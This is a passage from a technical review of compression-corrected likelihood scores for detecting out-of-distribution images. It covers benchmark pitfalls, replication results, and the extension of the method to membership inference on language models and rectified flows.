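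A middling AUROC can also mean a very high false-alarm rate when the user needs to catch nearly every anomaly. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested anomaly detectors for surveillance video at the cutoff that catches 90% of anomalous frames. Even with calibration on the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour. At ten frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so these detectors wrongly flagged about three quarters of the footage. The PNG correction has an AUROC of about 0.8 on SVHN, so under the Gaussian assumption, catching 90% of the house numbers would mean wrongly flagging about 54% of familiar photographs.

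### Training images, resizing and shared classes

Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from training images, so any score that rises for images outside the training set will do well in their test, whatever the images show. They consider the 0.618 for held-out CIFAR-10 close to the ideal of 0.5, but it is half as far above 0.5 as Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100, so part of Glow's result may reflect overfitting.

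A rough calculation, which assumes that all the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, suggests that comparing CIFAR-100 with held-out CIFAR-10 images would reduce the AUROC from 0.736 to about 0.63. By the same calculation, the AUROC of Glow's plain likelihood would fall from 0.582 to 0.52, which agrees with the 0.517 that Schirrmeister and colleagues measured on held-out images. PixelCNN++'s AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535, so it has little room to fall. On SVHN, Glow's AUROC would fall from 0.950 to about 0.91, so overfitting cannot account for the main result.

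Resizing can create a difference between datasets that has nothing to do with their content. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) tested a diffusion-based detector whose network takes 64×64 images. To blur CIFAR-10 and CelebA equally, they shrank the CelebA images to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets to 64×64. The detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502. Over twelve dataset pairs, correcting the resizing in this way reduced the average AUROC from 0.942 to 0.850.

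S is probably also sensitive to resizing, because resizing can blur an image, and blur may shorten the model's code length and the compressed file by different amounts. Serrà and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits slightly and shrank CelebA faces to less than a fifth of their width, but kept CIFAR-10 images at their original size. To check for this sensitivity, a user can shrink held-out in-distribution images, enlarge them again, and measure the AUROC when S is used to distinguish them from the originals. An AUROC far from 0.5 means that resizing alone changes the score.

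Shared classes, such as those that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have in common with CIFAR-10, instead make a detector look worse than it is. If a fraction s of the supposed OOD images is indistinguishable from familiar ones, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 1 − s/2, or 0.90 when s is 20%. Zhang and colleagues leave out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for this reason. Reporting results on such datasets separately is better, because leaving them out also removes some of the hardest cases.

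Small test sets add random error. When Novello and colleagues adjusted the AUROCs of standard detectors to be 99% sure of not understating the false-alarm rate, the values fell by roughly one to two percentage points, which is often more than the difference between the leading methods on these benchmarks.

### A short test protocol

1. Use held-out images on both sides, and resize both sets in the same way. Choose the compressor and the threshold on one part of the held-out data and measure the results on another.

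2. Test each pair of datasets in both directions. With the diffusion model in the comparison by Heng and colleagues, the complexity correction had an AUROC of 0.921 for SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, but 0.080 for CIFAR-10 after training on SVHN.

3. Include OOD data that are simpler than the training data and OOD data that are more complex. Blurred and noisy copies of held-out images provide both without changing the subject.

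4. Report compressed length alone as a baseline, flagging small files as well as large ones. The AUROC of 0.077 for large files on SVHN becomes 0.923 if small files count as OOD. Glow and FLIF together reached 0.950, so on this pair the trained model adds little to the file size.

5. Plot S against L(x) for held-out in-distribution images. If S rises with compressed length, some of the original bias remains, and the detector will raise false alarms on detailed images. If S falls, the subtraction removes too much, so simple familiar images cause false alarms and complex OOD images can pass as familiar.

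## Where the correction has helped and where it has failed

In the original experiments, the correction made simple images almost perfectly detectable and helped less with photographs. Using the FLIF compressor and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain only greyscale images, it rose from 0.010 or less to 1.000. The table shows the natural colour datasets, ordered by the AUROC of compressed length alone.

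| OOD dataset | Compressed length alone | Glow likelihood | Glow corrected | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PixelCNN++ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.452 | 0.646 | 0.859 | 0.643 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
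| TinyImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

SVHN has the smallest files relative to CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet has the largest. Glow's corrected AUROC falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, and PixelCNN++'s does the same except in the last two rows. In these tests, S therefore worked best on unfamiliar images that were simpler than the training data. Noise is the exception, because its files are very large but its AUROC is 1.000.

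The correction barely helped PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100. The corrected AUROC was 0.535, only slightly higher than the 0.514 for held-out CIFAR-10 images, so the score barely distinguishes images of new classes from unseen images of the training classes.

Serrà and colleagues also compared S with other groups' published AUROCs. Among detectors based on generative models, only WAIC, from Choi and colleagues, did better, with 1.000 on SVHN and 0.997 on CelebA. WAIC trains several models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, on the assumption that the log-likelihoods will vary more for unfamiliar images. *The Signal in the Noise* repeated this with five flows and got AUROCs of only 0.332 and 0.450, because the variance was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. Results for S also need checking by other groups.

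### Independent tests

Umapathi and colleagues ran the broadest test, training PixelCNN++ on five grey and six colour datasets and evaluating 72 pairs. They compared the correction with stirring and shaking, two methods that subtract the log-likelihoods of rotated or rearranged copies of an image from that of the original, which largely cancels the contribution of local detail.

On colour images, stirring did about 14% better on average than the correction with PNG, and 5% better than the correction with the shortest of several compressed files. The shortest-file version beat shaking by about 2%. On grey images, stirring led the PNG version by 6% and the shortest-file version by 2%. Stirring also did about 57% better than plain likelihood on colour images. If all these percentages are relative differences in average AUROC, the correction improved on plain likelihood for colour images by about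 38% with PNG and 50% with the shortest file.

These averages include easy cases, since 22 of the 72 pairs use noise or single-colour images as the OOD data. The version with the shortest file did poorly for some models trained on CIFAR-10 or LSUN classrooms, where stirring did very well.

Two groups tested the PNG correction in 2026. *The Signal in the Noise* used a continuous flow, which turns an image into noise by solving a differential equation. Kim and Yoon used a residual flow, built from many small invertible steps. Both took their in-distribution images from held-out test sets.

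| Training data | OOD data | Continuous flow, likelihood | Continuous flow, corrected | Residual flow, likelihood | Residual flow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.026 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | – | – | 0.028 | 0.733 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.800 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
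| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | – | – | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | – | – | 0.979 | 0.341 |

The two tests agree closely on SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, the pair for which the correction is best known. Kamkari and colleagues ran a third test with a flow built from spline curves, and the correction raised the result from 0.063 to 0.835, so the gain on this pair is real and does not depend on one type of flow.

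The original result for CelebA has not held up as well. After training on CIFAR-10, the corrected AUROC was 0.863 in the original, but 0.615 and 0.625 in the 2026 tests and 0.479 in Kamkari and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference arises because the original compared CelebA with training images. The rough Gaussian adjustment used earlier for CIFAR-100 lowers 0.863 to about 0.79. The compressor explains some of the rest, since the original AUROC with PNG was 0.794 before any such adjustment.

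For models trained on SVHN, the likelihood already worked, and the correction made it worse in two of the three tests. Kamkari and colleagues saw the AUROC fall from 0.987 to 0.771 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.996 to 0.639 on CelebA, drops similar to those for the continuous flow. Schirrmeister and colleagues had found nearly the same drop on CIFAR-10 with Glow. The residual flow was the exception and lost almost nothing. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that such corrections overfit to the well-known failures because researchers often leave the easy pairs out of their comparisons.

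Results on grey images also differ. For models trained on MNIST, the correction lowered the AUROC on FashionMNIST from 0.979 to 0.341 with the residual flow, but only from 1.000 to 0.945 with the spline flow. The image format may be one reason, since Kim and Yoon copied the grey channel into three colour channels, while Kamkari and colleagues kept one. A trained flow can learn that the three channels are identical and use few bits for the copies. PNG does not predict one channel from another, so it probably uses more bits for them, especially in detailed images. Subtracting the file size would then penalize the detailed FashionMNIST images too heavily.

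In the opposite direction, the residual flow had an AUROC of 0.880 on MNIST without any correction. Kim and Yoon list this pair among the known failures of likelihood, but their own model didn't fail on it, so their result of 0.881 is weak evidence about whether the correction can repair a reversal. The spline flow is a better test, and its AUROC rose from 0.073 without the correction to 0.939 with it.

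### The conflict over models trained on faces

Results disagree most for models trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.016 to 0.800 in one test and lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 in the other. Chance variation cannot explain the disagreement, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.077 is 0.075 to 0.080.

One obvious possible explanation is the formula. *The Signal in the Noise* expresses both terms in bits per dimension and compresses the resized image before normalization, as the original method requires. Kim and Yoon define the score as −log p(x) minus the "bit length" of the PNG file. They don't state the base of the logarithm or mention dividing by the number of values. Omitting the division from both terms would not change the ranking, but using different units for the two terms would.

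The reported results are inconsistent with dividing only the log-likelihood or only the file size. If only the log-likelihood had been divided, file size would dominate the score, and a model trained on SVHN would have an AUROC of about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 instead of the reported 0.991. If only the file size had been divided, the correction would be too small to matter, yet it raised the AUROC on SVHN by more than 0.7 for three models.

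A natural logarithm is harder to rule out. It would in effect multiply the file size by 1.44, which favours the detection of simple images and could help explain the high AUROC on SVHN after training on CelebA. But the heavier weight should also have hurt the detection of CIFAR-10 after training on SVHN, where the residual flow lost far less than the continuous one. A weight below 1 would explain the small loss but not the large gain. A difference in units alone is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

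The result of 0.077 is also surprising given another row of the same table. When the continuous flow was trained on SVHN, subtracting PNG sizes made faces harder to detect, which suggests that faces have larger files than house numbers. Published FLIF rates are consistent with this, at 4.44 bits per dimension for CelebA and 2.93 for SVHN. PNG sizes do not depend on the generative model, so when the model is trained on faces, the same difference should raise the scores of house numbers relative to those of faces.

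The AUROC can still fall, because it depends on the gap between the average scores relative to their spread. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.179 means that house numbers score on average 0.92 standard deviations below faces, and an AUROC of 0.077 means 1.43. The standard deviation here is that of the difference between a random house-number score and a random face score. If the subtraction narrowed the gap, it must have shrunk the spread by more than a third, which is possible because code length and file size tend to rise together. But the flow would also have to save more bits on house numbers than PNG does, or the gap would have closed.

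The datasets may also differ, because papers crop or shrink CelebA photographs to 32×32 in different ways. Before correction, models trained on CelebA had AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.582 for the residual flow, 0.728 for the continuous flow and 0.921 for the spline flow, which used a cropped version of the faces. A tight crop removes background, which changes both the likelihood and the file size.

Chauhan and colleagues found that the PNG correction detected SVHN well with VAEs trained on CelebA, which favours the higher figure. The correction probably helps on this pair in most set-ups, but it is worth testing first on any model trained on faces. Reporting the model's average code length and the average PNG size for both faces and house numbers would help resolve the conflict. S ranks the two datasets correctly on average only if PNG size drops more than the model's code length from faces to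 house numbers.

Results disagree less for models trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where the correction helped neither flow. The continuous flow's results suggest a reason. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihood could not separate faces from CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.496), and subtracting file size raised the AUROC to 0.615. Faces therefore probably had smaller files than CIFAR-10 images in this test. When the model is trained on faces instead, that difference makes CIFAR-10 images harder to detect after the correction, which may have caused the AUROC to fall from 0.728 to 0.224.

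### Why some pairs improve and others get worse

The average scores of the unfamiliar and the familiar data differ by

gap in S = gap in the model's code length − gap in compressed length

where each gap is the OOD average minus the in-distribution average. The gap in compressed length is negative for SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, which helps detection, and positive in the reverse direction, which hurts it. With FLIF rates of 4.19 and 2.93, a model trained on SVHN must spend more than 1.26 extra bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images just to keep them above the familiar ones. The likelihood alone needs only a positive gap.

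When two datasets compress to similar file sizes, subtracting the compressed length barely changes the likelihood gap between them, and detection depends on how differently the model encodes them. For CIFAR-100 the difference is only 0.06 in the PixelCNN++ averages of Serrà and colleagues. Pictures of wolves and dogs contain much the same fur, grass and blur, and such detail accounts for most of the code length.

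The correction can still help a little by removing variation that the model and the compressor share. Suppose the mean code lengths of two datasets differ by 0.06 bits per dimension, and code lengths within each dataset have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.53. If subtracting file size cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 and leaves the difference in means unchanged, the AUROC rises only to 0.57. A better compressor can reduce the spread further, but it cannot add information about content that is missing from the model's code length.

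The losses on complex images may be avoidable. Before applying stirring or shaking, Umapathi and colleagues flag any image with an extremely low likelihood. For Glow, they set this cutoff from the 99.5th percentile of the training data. The same filter could be applied before S, with S used only for the images that pass. The likelihood of a flow trained on SVHN has an AUROC of about 0.98 on CIFAR-10, so the filter should recover much of what the subtraction loses, though it would add some false alarms. It would not help with CIFAR-100, where neither score works well.

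### How other detectors compare

The next table lists five detectors that work without a compressor beside the PNG correction. Typicality, Density of States and the latent-noise test use the same continuous flow as the correction, which comes from *The Signal in the Noise*. The results for local dimension come from the spline flow of Kamkari and colleagues. The detector based on pretrained features uses only an image classifier, and its results come from Kim and Yoon.

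| Training data | OOD data | PNG correction | Typicality | Density of States | Latent noise | Local dimension | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
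| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The simplest alternative is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. It beats the correction on five of the six pairs in the table and on eight of the ten that Kim and Yoon tested. Anyone who only wants to fix the SVHN failure can therefore do so without a compressor.

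Typicality fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods. Under a CIFAR-10 model, the likelihoods of faces cluster near the CIFAR-10 average, while those of CIFAR-10 images spread widely on both sides. Faces then look more typical than the training data, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. Serrà and colleagues ran the same kind of test with Glow and got AUROCs of 0.845 on SVHN and 0.458 on CelebA, well below their results for S with FLIF. Typicality may therefore outperform S only when S uses a weaker compressor such as PNG.

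Density of States applies a similar idea to the log-likelihood and its two components. It estimates how common each value is among the training images and adds up the logarithms of these estimates. It does slightly better than typicality on all six pairs but fails on the same pair.

Kamkari and colleagues pair the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension. For a flow, they compute the matrix of derivatives that maps small changes in the latent vector to changes in the image. They estimate the dimension by counting the matrix's singular values above a cutoff, which gives the number of directions the flow does not shrink almost to zero. An image passes only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough.

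The results depend on the cutoff. Kamkari and colleagues choose it so that the average dimension of a sample of training images matches an estimate from local principal component analysis, a standard method that uses neighbouring data points. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.936 on SVHN, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed cutoffs.

Their AUROC is also more generous than the usual one. At each false-alarm rate, it uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD images, but a user could not find that pair without OOD data. The options include switching off the dimension threshold, so the AUROC can never be lower than with the likelihood alone. This partly explains why the method shows no loss on models trained on SVHN. The method also needs the full matrix of derivatives for each image, which *The Signal in the Noise* describes as too much computation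 for modern continuous flows.

The latent-noise test uses the fact that a flow should turn a familiar image into Gaussian noise. The 3,072 latent values of one image should then look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which makes it possible to test a single image. *The Signal in the Noise* checks two properties:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the values departs from a Gaussian.
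- The power spectrum measures how strongly the values vary at each spatial frequency. For independent Gaussian noise, its standard deviation equals its mean, and repeating patterns push the ratio above 1.

The final score compares each of the two statistics with its values on held-out familiar images and takes the more extreme result. It needs no likelihood or compressor, and it beat the PNG correction on all six pairs. On the 19 kinds of altered CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.85, against 0.78 for Density of States, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood.

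This test has its own weakness with simple images. The flow does not turn large areas of constant background into proper Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so some plain but familiar images get very high scores. The test's AUROC was only 0.60 for changes in contrast and 0.671 for faces after training on CIFAR-10. As with S, photographs of similar complexity remain difficult to tell apart.

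Of the methods in the table, only the one using pretrained features does well on every pair. Kim and Yoon use a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet to extract internal features from all the in-distribution training images, and store them. A new image's score is the highest cosine similarity between its features and the stored ones, and a low score marks the image as OOD. Their two lowest AUROCs over ten pairs were 0.945 for detecting MNIST against FashionMNIST training images and 0.953 for detecting SVHN against CIFAR-100 training images.

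This comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on a large labelled collection that includes many of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, while the generative models had only their own training data.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors are designed to measure something other than what their users want to know. They mainly criticize detectors based on classifiers. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not distinguish a new class from an old one. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a standard detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537.

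To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, they trained a linear classifier on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have these labels, so the classifier's performance is a rough upper limit. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on their hardest ImageNet test.

Detectors that measure a classifier's uncertainty have a related problem. A photograph containing several objects may have no single correct label, so the classifier is uncertain even though the image is familiar. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating such images from unfamiliar ones.

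Li and colleagues extend the criticism to generative models, because deciding whether an image is OOD requires the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution), and the likelihood gives only the denominator. They add that typicality does not solve the problem, because it has several definitions and the choice among them can be arbitrary. Kim and Yoon's results support this. When they trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, typicality had an AUROC of 0.969 when measured from the log-likelihood and 0.006 when measured from the length of the latent vector.

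S is already a ratio, with the compressor's distribution in the numerator, which answers the objection to using likelihood alone. But the numerator is still a guess about what unfamiliar data look like. This guess helps with house numbers and plain colours, which a compressor encodes in far fewer bits than ordinary photographs. It adds almost nothing for CIFAR-100, because images of wolves and dogs compress to about the same size. S then ranks the images largely by the model's likelihood, so the original objection still applies.

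Another argument for using compression length is that learning the numerator from examples is also risky. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but it missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A compressor doesn't rely on assumptions about which objects will appear, so a poor choice of examples can't cause this kind of error.

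The AUROC of 0.995 from pretrained features is weak evidence against the critique, even though this detector also relies on distance in feature space. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their objection concerns cases where the features do not separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and Kim and Yoon's ten pairs hardly test such cases. A harder test would use photographs of new classes with the same resolution, style and file size as the training images.

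Li and colleagues also question whether detection is always the right goal. A hospital that buys a new scanner may want a model that still works on slightly noisier images instead of rejecting them. S responds to noise and blur whether or not the subject of the image has changed, so it is better suited to users who want to detect changes in image quality than to those who care only about new kinds of object.

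## The same correction for text and for detecting training data

Membership inference tests whether a given example was in a model's training data. Auditors use it to look for private material, copyrighted material, and test questions in that data. Researchers call the examples in the training data members and all others non-members. The simplest test treats a high likelihood as a sign of membership, because training raises the likelihood of the training examples.

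Simplicity bias causes errors in this test, as it does in Bishop's rule. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated texts with the language model GPT-2, ranked them by likelihood, and checked which ones GPT-2 had memorized. Most of the false alarms contained one phrase repeated many times. Such text is easy to predict after the first few repetitions, whether or not it was in the training data. Plain images cause the same error in image models.

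### Comparing a language model with zlib

One of the remedies that Carlini and colleagues tried was to compare GPT-2 with zlib, a compression library that uses the same method as gzip. A repeated phrase takes zlib very few bytes, so a high likelihood for such a phrase no longer counts as evidence of memorization. Their score is a ratio:

log-perplexity / size of the zlib-compressed text

Log-perplexity is a language model's average negative log-likelihood per token, where a token is a word or word fragment. A low ratio of log-perplexity to compressed length suggests that the text was in the training data.

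Carlini and colleagues applied each score to three sets of 200,000 generated texts and inspected 100 high-ranking texts from each set. Perplexity alone found 9, 3 and 39 memorized texts, while the zlib ratio found 59, 46 and 67. A ratio that used the smallest GPT-2 model in place of zlib found 41, 42 and 58. Zlib was the better reference by this count, but it mostly found text that is common on the web, such as licences and news headlines. It found only one random-looking string, compared with 13 for the small GPT-2.

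These counts measure precision among the top-ranked texts, so they aren't comparable with an AUROC. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) later found that dividing perplexity by zlib size improved the ranking only marginally, as did multiplying the two.

The ratio also divides an average per token by the size of the whole file, so a longer text gets a lower ratio simply because its file is larger. This made little difference in the original experiment, where all the texts were 256 tokens long. For texts of mixed length, the numerator and denominator should both be totals or both be averages.

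### Dividing instead of subtracting

The corrected score S subtracts the compressed length, whereas the zlib score divides by it. The next table shows the difference for four texts of about 240 characters, using invented but plausible numbers in total bits. For every score, a lower value suggests that the text was in the training data.

| Text | In the training data? | Model's code length | zlib size | Ratio | Difference |
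|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is late." twenty times | No | 40 | 180 | 0.22 | −140 |
| Ordinary sentence | No | 240 | 1,200 | 0.20 | −960 |
| Another ordinary sentence | Yes | 60 | 1,200 | 0.05 | −1,140 |
| Sentence full of names and numbers | No | 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 | −1,200 |

The model's code length alone makes the repetitive text look the most memorized. Both corrections rank the true member above it. But the difference ranks the sentence full of names and numbers as the most likely member, while the ratio ranks it last.

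Subtracting the zlib size fails here because a language model encodes ordinary text in a small fraction of the bits that zlib needs. If that fraction is about a fifth for all unseen text, the model saves more bits on more complex text, and subtracting the full zlib size overcorrects. Multiplying the zlib size by 0.2 before subtracting would put the four texts in the right order. The ratio orders them correctly without a weight, because a constant factor between the two code lengths scales every ratio equally.

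For the same reason, the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking by ratio, although it changes the ranking by S. The six bytes of fixed overhead that zlib adds to every file shift every S equally, so they don't affect that ranking. They do affect the ratios unevenly, because they make up about a quarter of the compressed repetitive text but only 4% of the compressed ordinary text. Removing them would raise the ratio from 0.22 to 0.30 for the repetitive text and from 0.20 to 0.21 for the ordinary one.

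Unlike S, the ratio also can't be justified as a likelihood ratio. Subtracting code lengths is equivalent to dividing one probability by another, but dividing code lengths is not, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't apply to the ratio. The two scores share only one cutoff, where the ratio is 1 and S is zero, provided both code lengths are totals in the same unit.

### Tests on large language models

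The AUROC measures how well a score ranks members above non-members. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the Pile, the text collection used to train it. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.513 and zlib 0.515. Only code from GitHub gave either score an AUROC above 0.6.

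Duan and colleagues give two reasons for these near-random results. Developers train large language models on huge collections, usually in only about one pass, which leaves little trace of any one document. Non-members also share much of their wording with members. In the Wikipedia test set, more than 30% of seven-word runs also occurred in the training data.

Earlier papers had reported much higher figures, but often on benchmarks whose members and non-members differ in more than membership. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that examine the text without querying the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false-alarm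 rate, while the best published membership test caught 43.2%. Looking for dates in the text caught 52.3%. These classifiers beat the published results on all eight datasets the paper examined.

Image benchmarks can have the same problem. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested recent text and image benchmarks with similar blind classifiers and found severe shifts in most, but LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, was largely unaffected. Das and colleagues had earlier identified 8.9% of LAION-MI's members from the captions alone at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published test. Both results can hold because members and non-members can match well on average and still differ clearly in a few examples.

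The next table compares likelihood with the zlib ratio for different choices of non-members. The results for WikiMIA and for non-members with little shared wording come from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026). The rest come from Duan and colleagues.

| Data | Non-members | Model | Likelihood | zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Same source and period | Pythia 12B | 0.516 | 0.524 |
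| Wikipedia | Written later | Pythia 12B | 0.680 | 0.607 |
| WikiMIA, 128 words | Written later | Mean of four models | 0.671 | 0.683 |
| GitHub | Same source | Pythia 6.9B | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| GitHub | Little shared wording | Pythia 6.9B | 0.879 | 0.909 |
| Generated maths problems | Same source | Pythia 6.9B | 0.485 | 0.481 |
| Generated maths problems | Little shared wording | Pythia 6.9B | 0.929 | 0.810 |

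The choice of non-members changes the AUROC by up to 0.44, compared with at most 0.12 for the choice of score. It also affects how the two scores compare. On the maths problems, zlib looks much worse than likelihood when the non-members have unusual wording, but both are slightly below chance when members and non-members come from the same source. A benchmark whose non-members differ from its members in this way tests for OOD data more than for membership.

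The most careful comparison so far is by Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*. They used OLMo 2, a family of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters whose full training data is public. They chose members and non-members with matching word frequencies and, where possible, dates and quality. They also removed any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-word runs in the training data. A blind word-count classifier then scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind of text.

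The zlib ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.68, the highest of 15 methods that need no labelled examples. Plain perplexity had 0.65, and the average over all the methods was 0.58. On matched data, the zlib ratio scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher than perplexity at every model size, a far smaller gain than the correction gave on SVHN.

The zlib ratio's AUROC varied widely between kinds of text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the largest. On general web text, it was only 0.59 for the smallest model. The mean of 0.68 therefore overstates what an auditor can expect on ordinary web pages. The filter may also help all the methods somewhat, since Duan and colleagues found that removing non-members with familiar wording raises the AUROC. A word-count classifier would not detect this effect because it ignores word order.

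Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with random ones. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUROC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. The reason may be that the random members were easier to predict and compressed to much smaller files. Their low perplexity would then reflect their simplicity rather than their membership, and the ratio would overcorrect for that simplicity. Whatever the cause, the zlib ratio still depended on how the members were chosen, despite its correction for complexity.

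A better reference may not raise these figures much. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used many reference language models to calibrate the test, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models trained for one pass over their data.

### Rectified flows

Image models that go through their training data many times leave a stronger trace. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, studied rectified flows, which turn noise into images along nearly straight paths. During training, the network receives a mixture of an image x and random noise, t · x + (1 − t) · noise, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image, x − noise. The noise averages to zero. If the network has memorized x, its predictions averaged over many noise draws should therefore equal x. Rao and Moyer measure the error of this average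 over five draws:

T(x) = ‖x − average prediction‖²

A low T suggests that x was a training image, but simple images have a low T even if they weren't in the training set. On held-out images, the correlation between T and compressed size was 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN and 0.78 for TinyImageNet. On training images it was lower, at 0.60, 0.85 and 0.53. Memorization should lower the correlation, because a network can reproduce a memorized image well even if the image is complex.

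Rao and Moyer cite Serrà and colleagues for the bias and divide T by the size of the image's JPEG file. The table shows the AUROC and the share of training images detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | AUROC, T | AUROC, corrected | Caught, T | Caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.751 | 0.849 | 3.1% | 27.9% |
| SVHN | 0.709 | 0.794 | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.764 | 0.930 | 5.3% | 50.0% |

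The gain is largest at the strict threshold. Without the correction, the lowest values of T probably come mostly from plain images, including many non-members, so a strict threshold catches few members. Members and non-members were random halves of the same dataset, so a difference in date or topic cannot explain these results.

JPEG is usually lossy, which would make it unsuitable for S. Here the file size only has to rise and fall with T, which is a squared error and not a number of bits. Rao and Moyer checked the relation by fitting

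log T = β · log(file size) + constant

For JPEG, β was 1.08 on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on TinyImageNet, so dividing by the plain file size removes most of the trend. For PNG, β was only 0.49 and 0.78, so dividing by the full file size would overcorrect and make complex images look memorized, as too large a weight does in S. With the fitted exponents, PNG still raised the AUROC to 0.820 and 0.851. The best compressor for S may therefore not be the best for another statistic, and a user should fit β before dividing.

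The correction helped much less when T used a single noise draw, raising AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07. The randomness of the draw probably hides much of the effect of complexity. Rao and Moyer do not apply the correction to flows that work on an autoencoder's hidden codes instead of pixels, which is how many large image generators work.

### A base language model in the compressor's place

For OOD detection in text, a user often has a better reference than zlib. Developers commonly take a general language model, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on text from one domain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the two models together:

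score = −log p(x | fine-tuned model) + log p(x | base model)

This score is S without the division by d, and with the base model's code length in place of the file size. A high score means fine-tuning did little to improve the model's prediction of the text, so the text is probably OOD. Schirrmeister and colleagues did the same with a general image model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

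| In-distribution text | OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups posts | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS voice commands | Commands of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 user requests | Requests outside its 150 classes | 0.821 | 0.917 |
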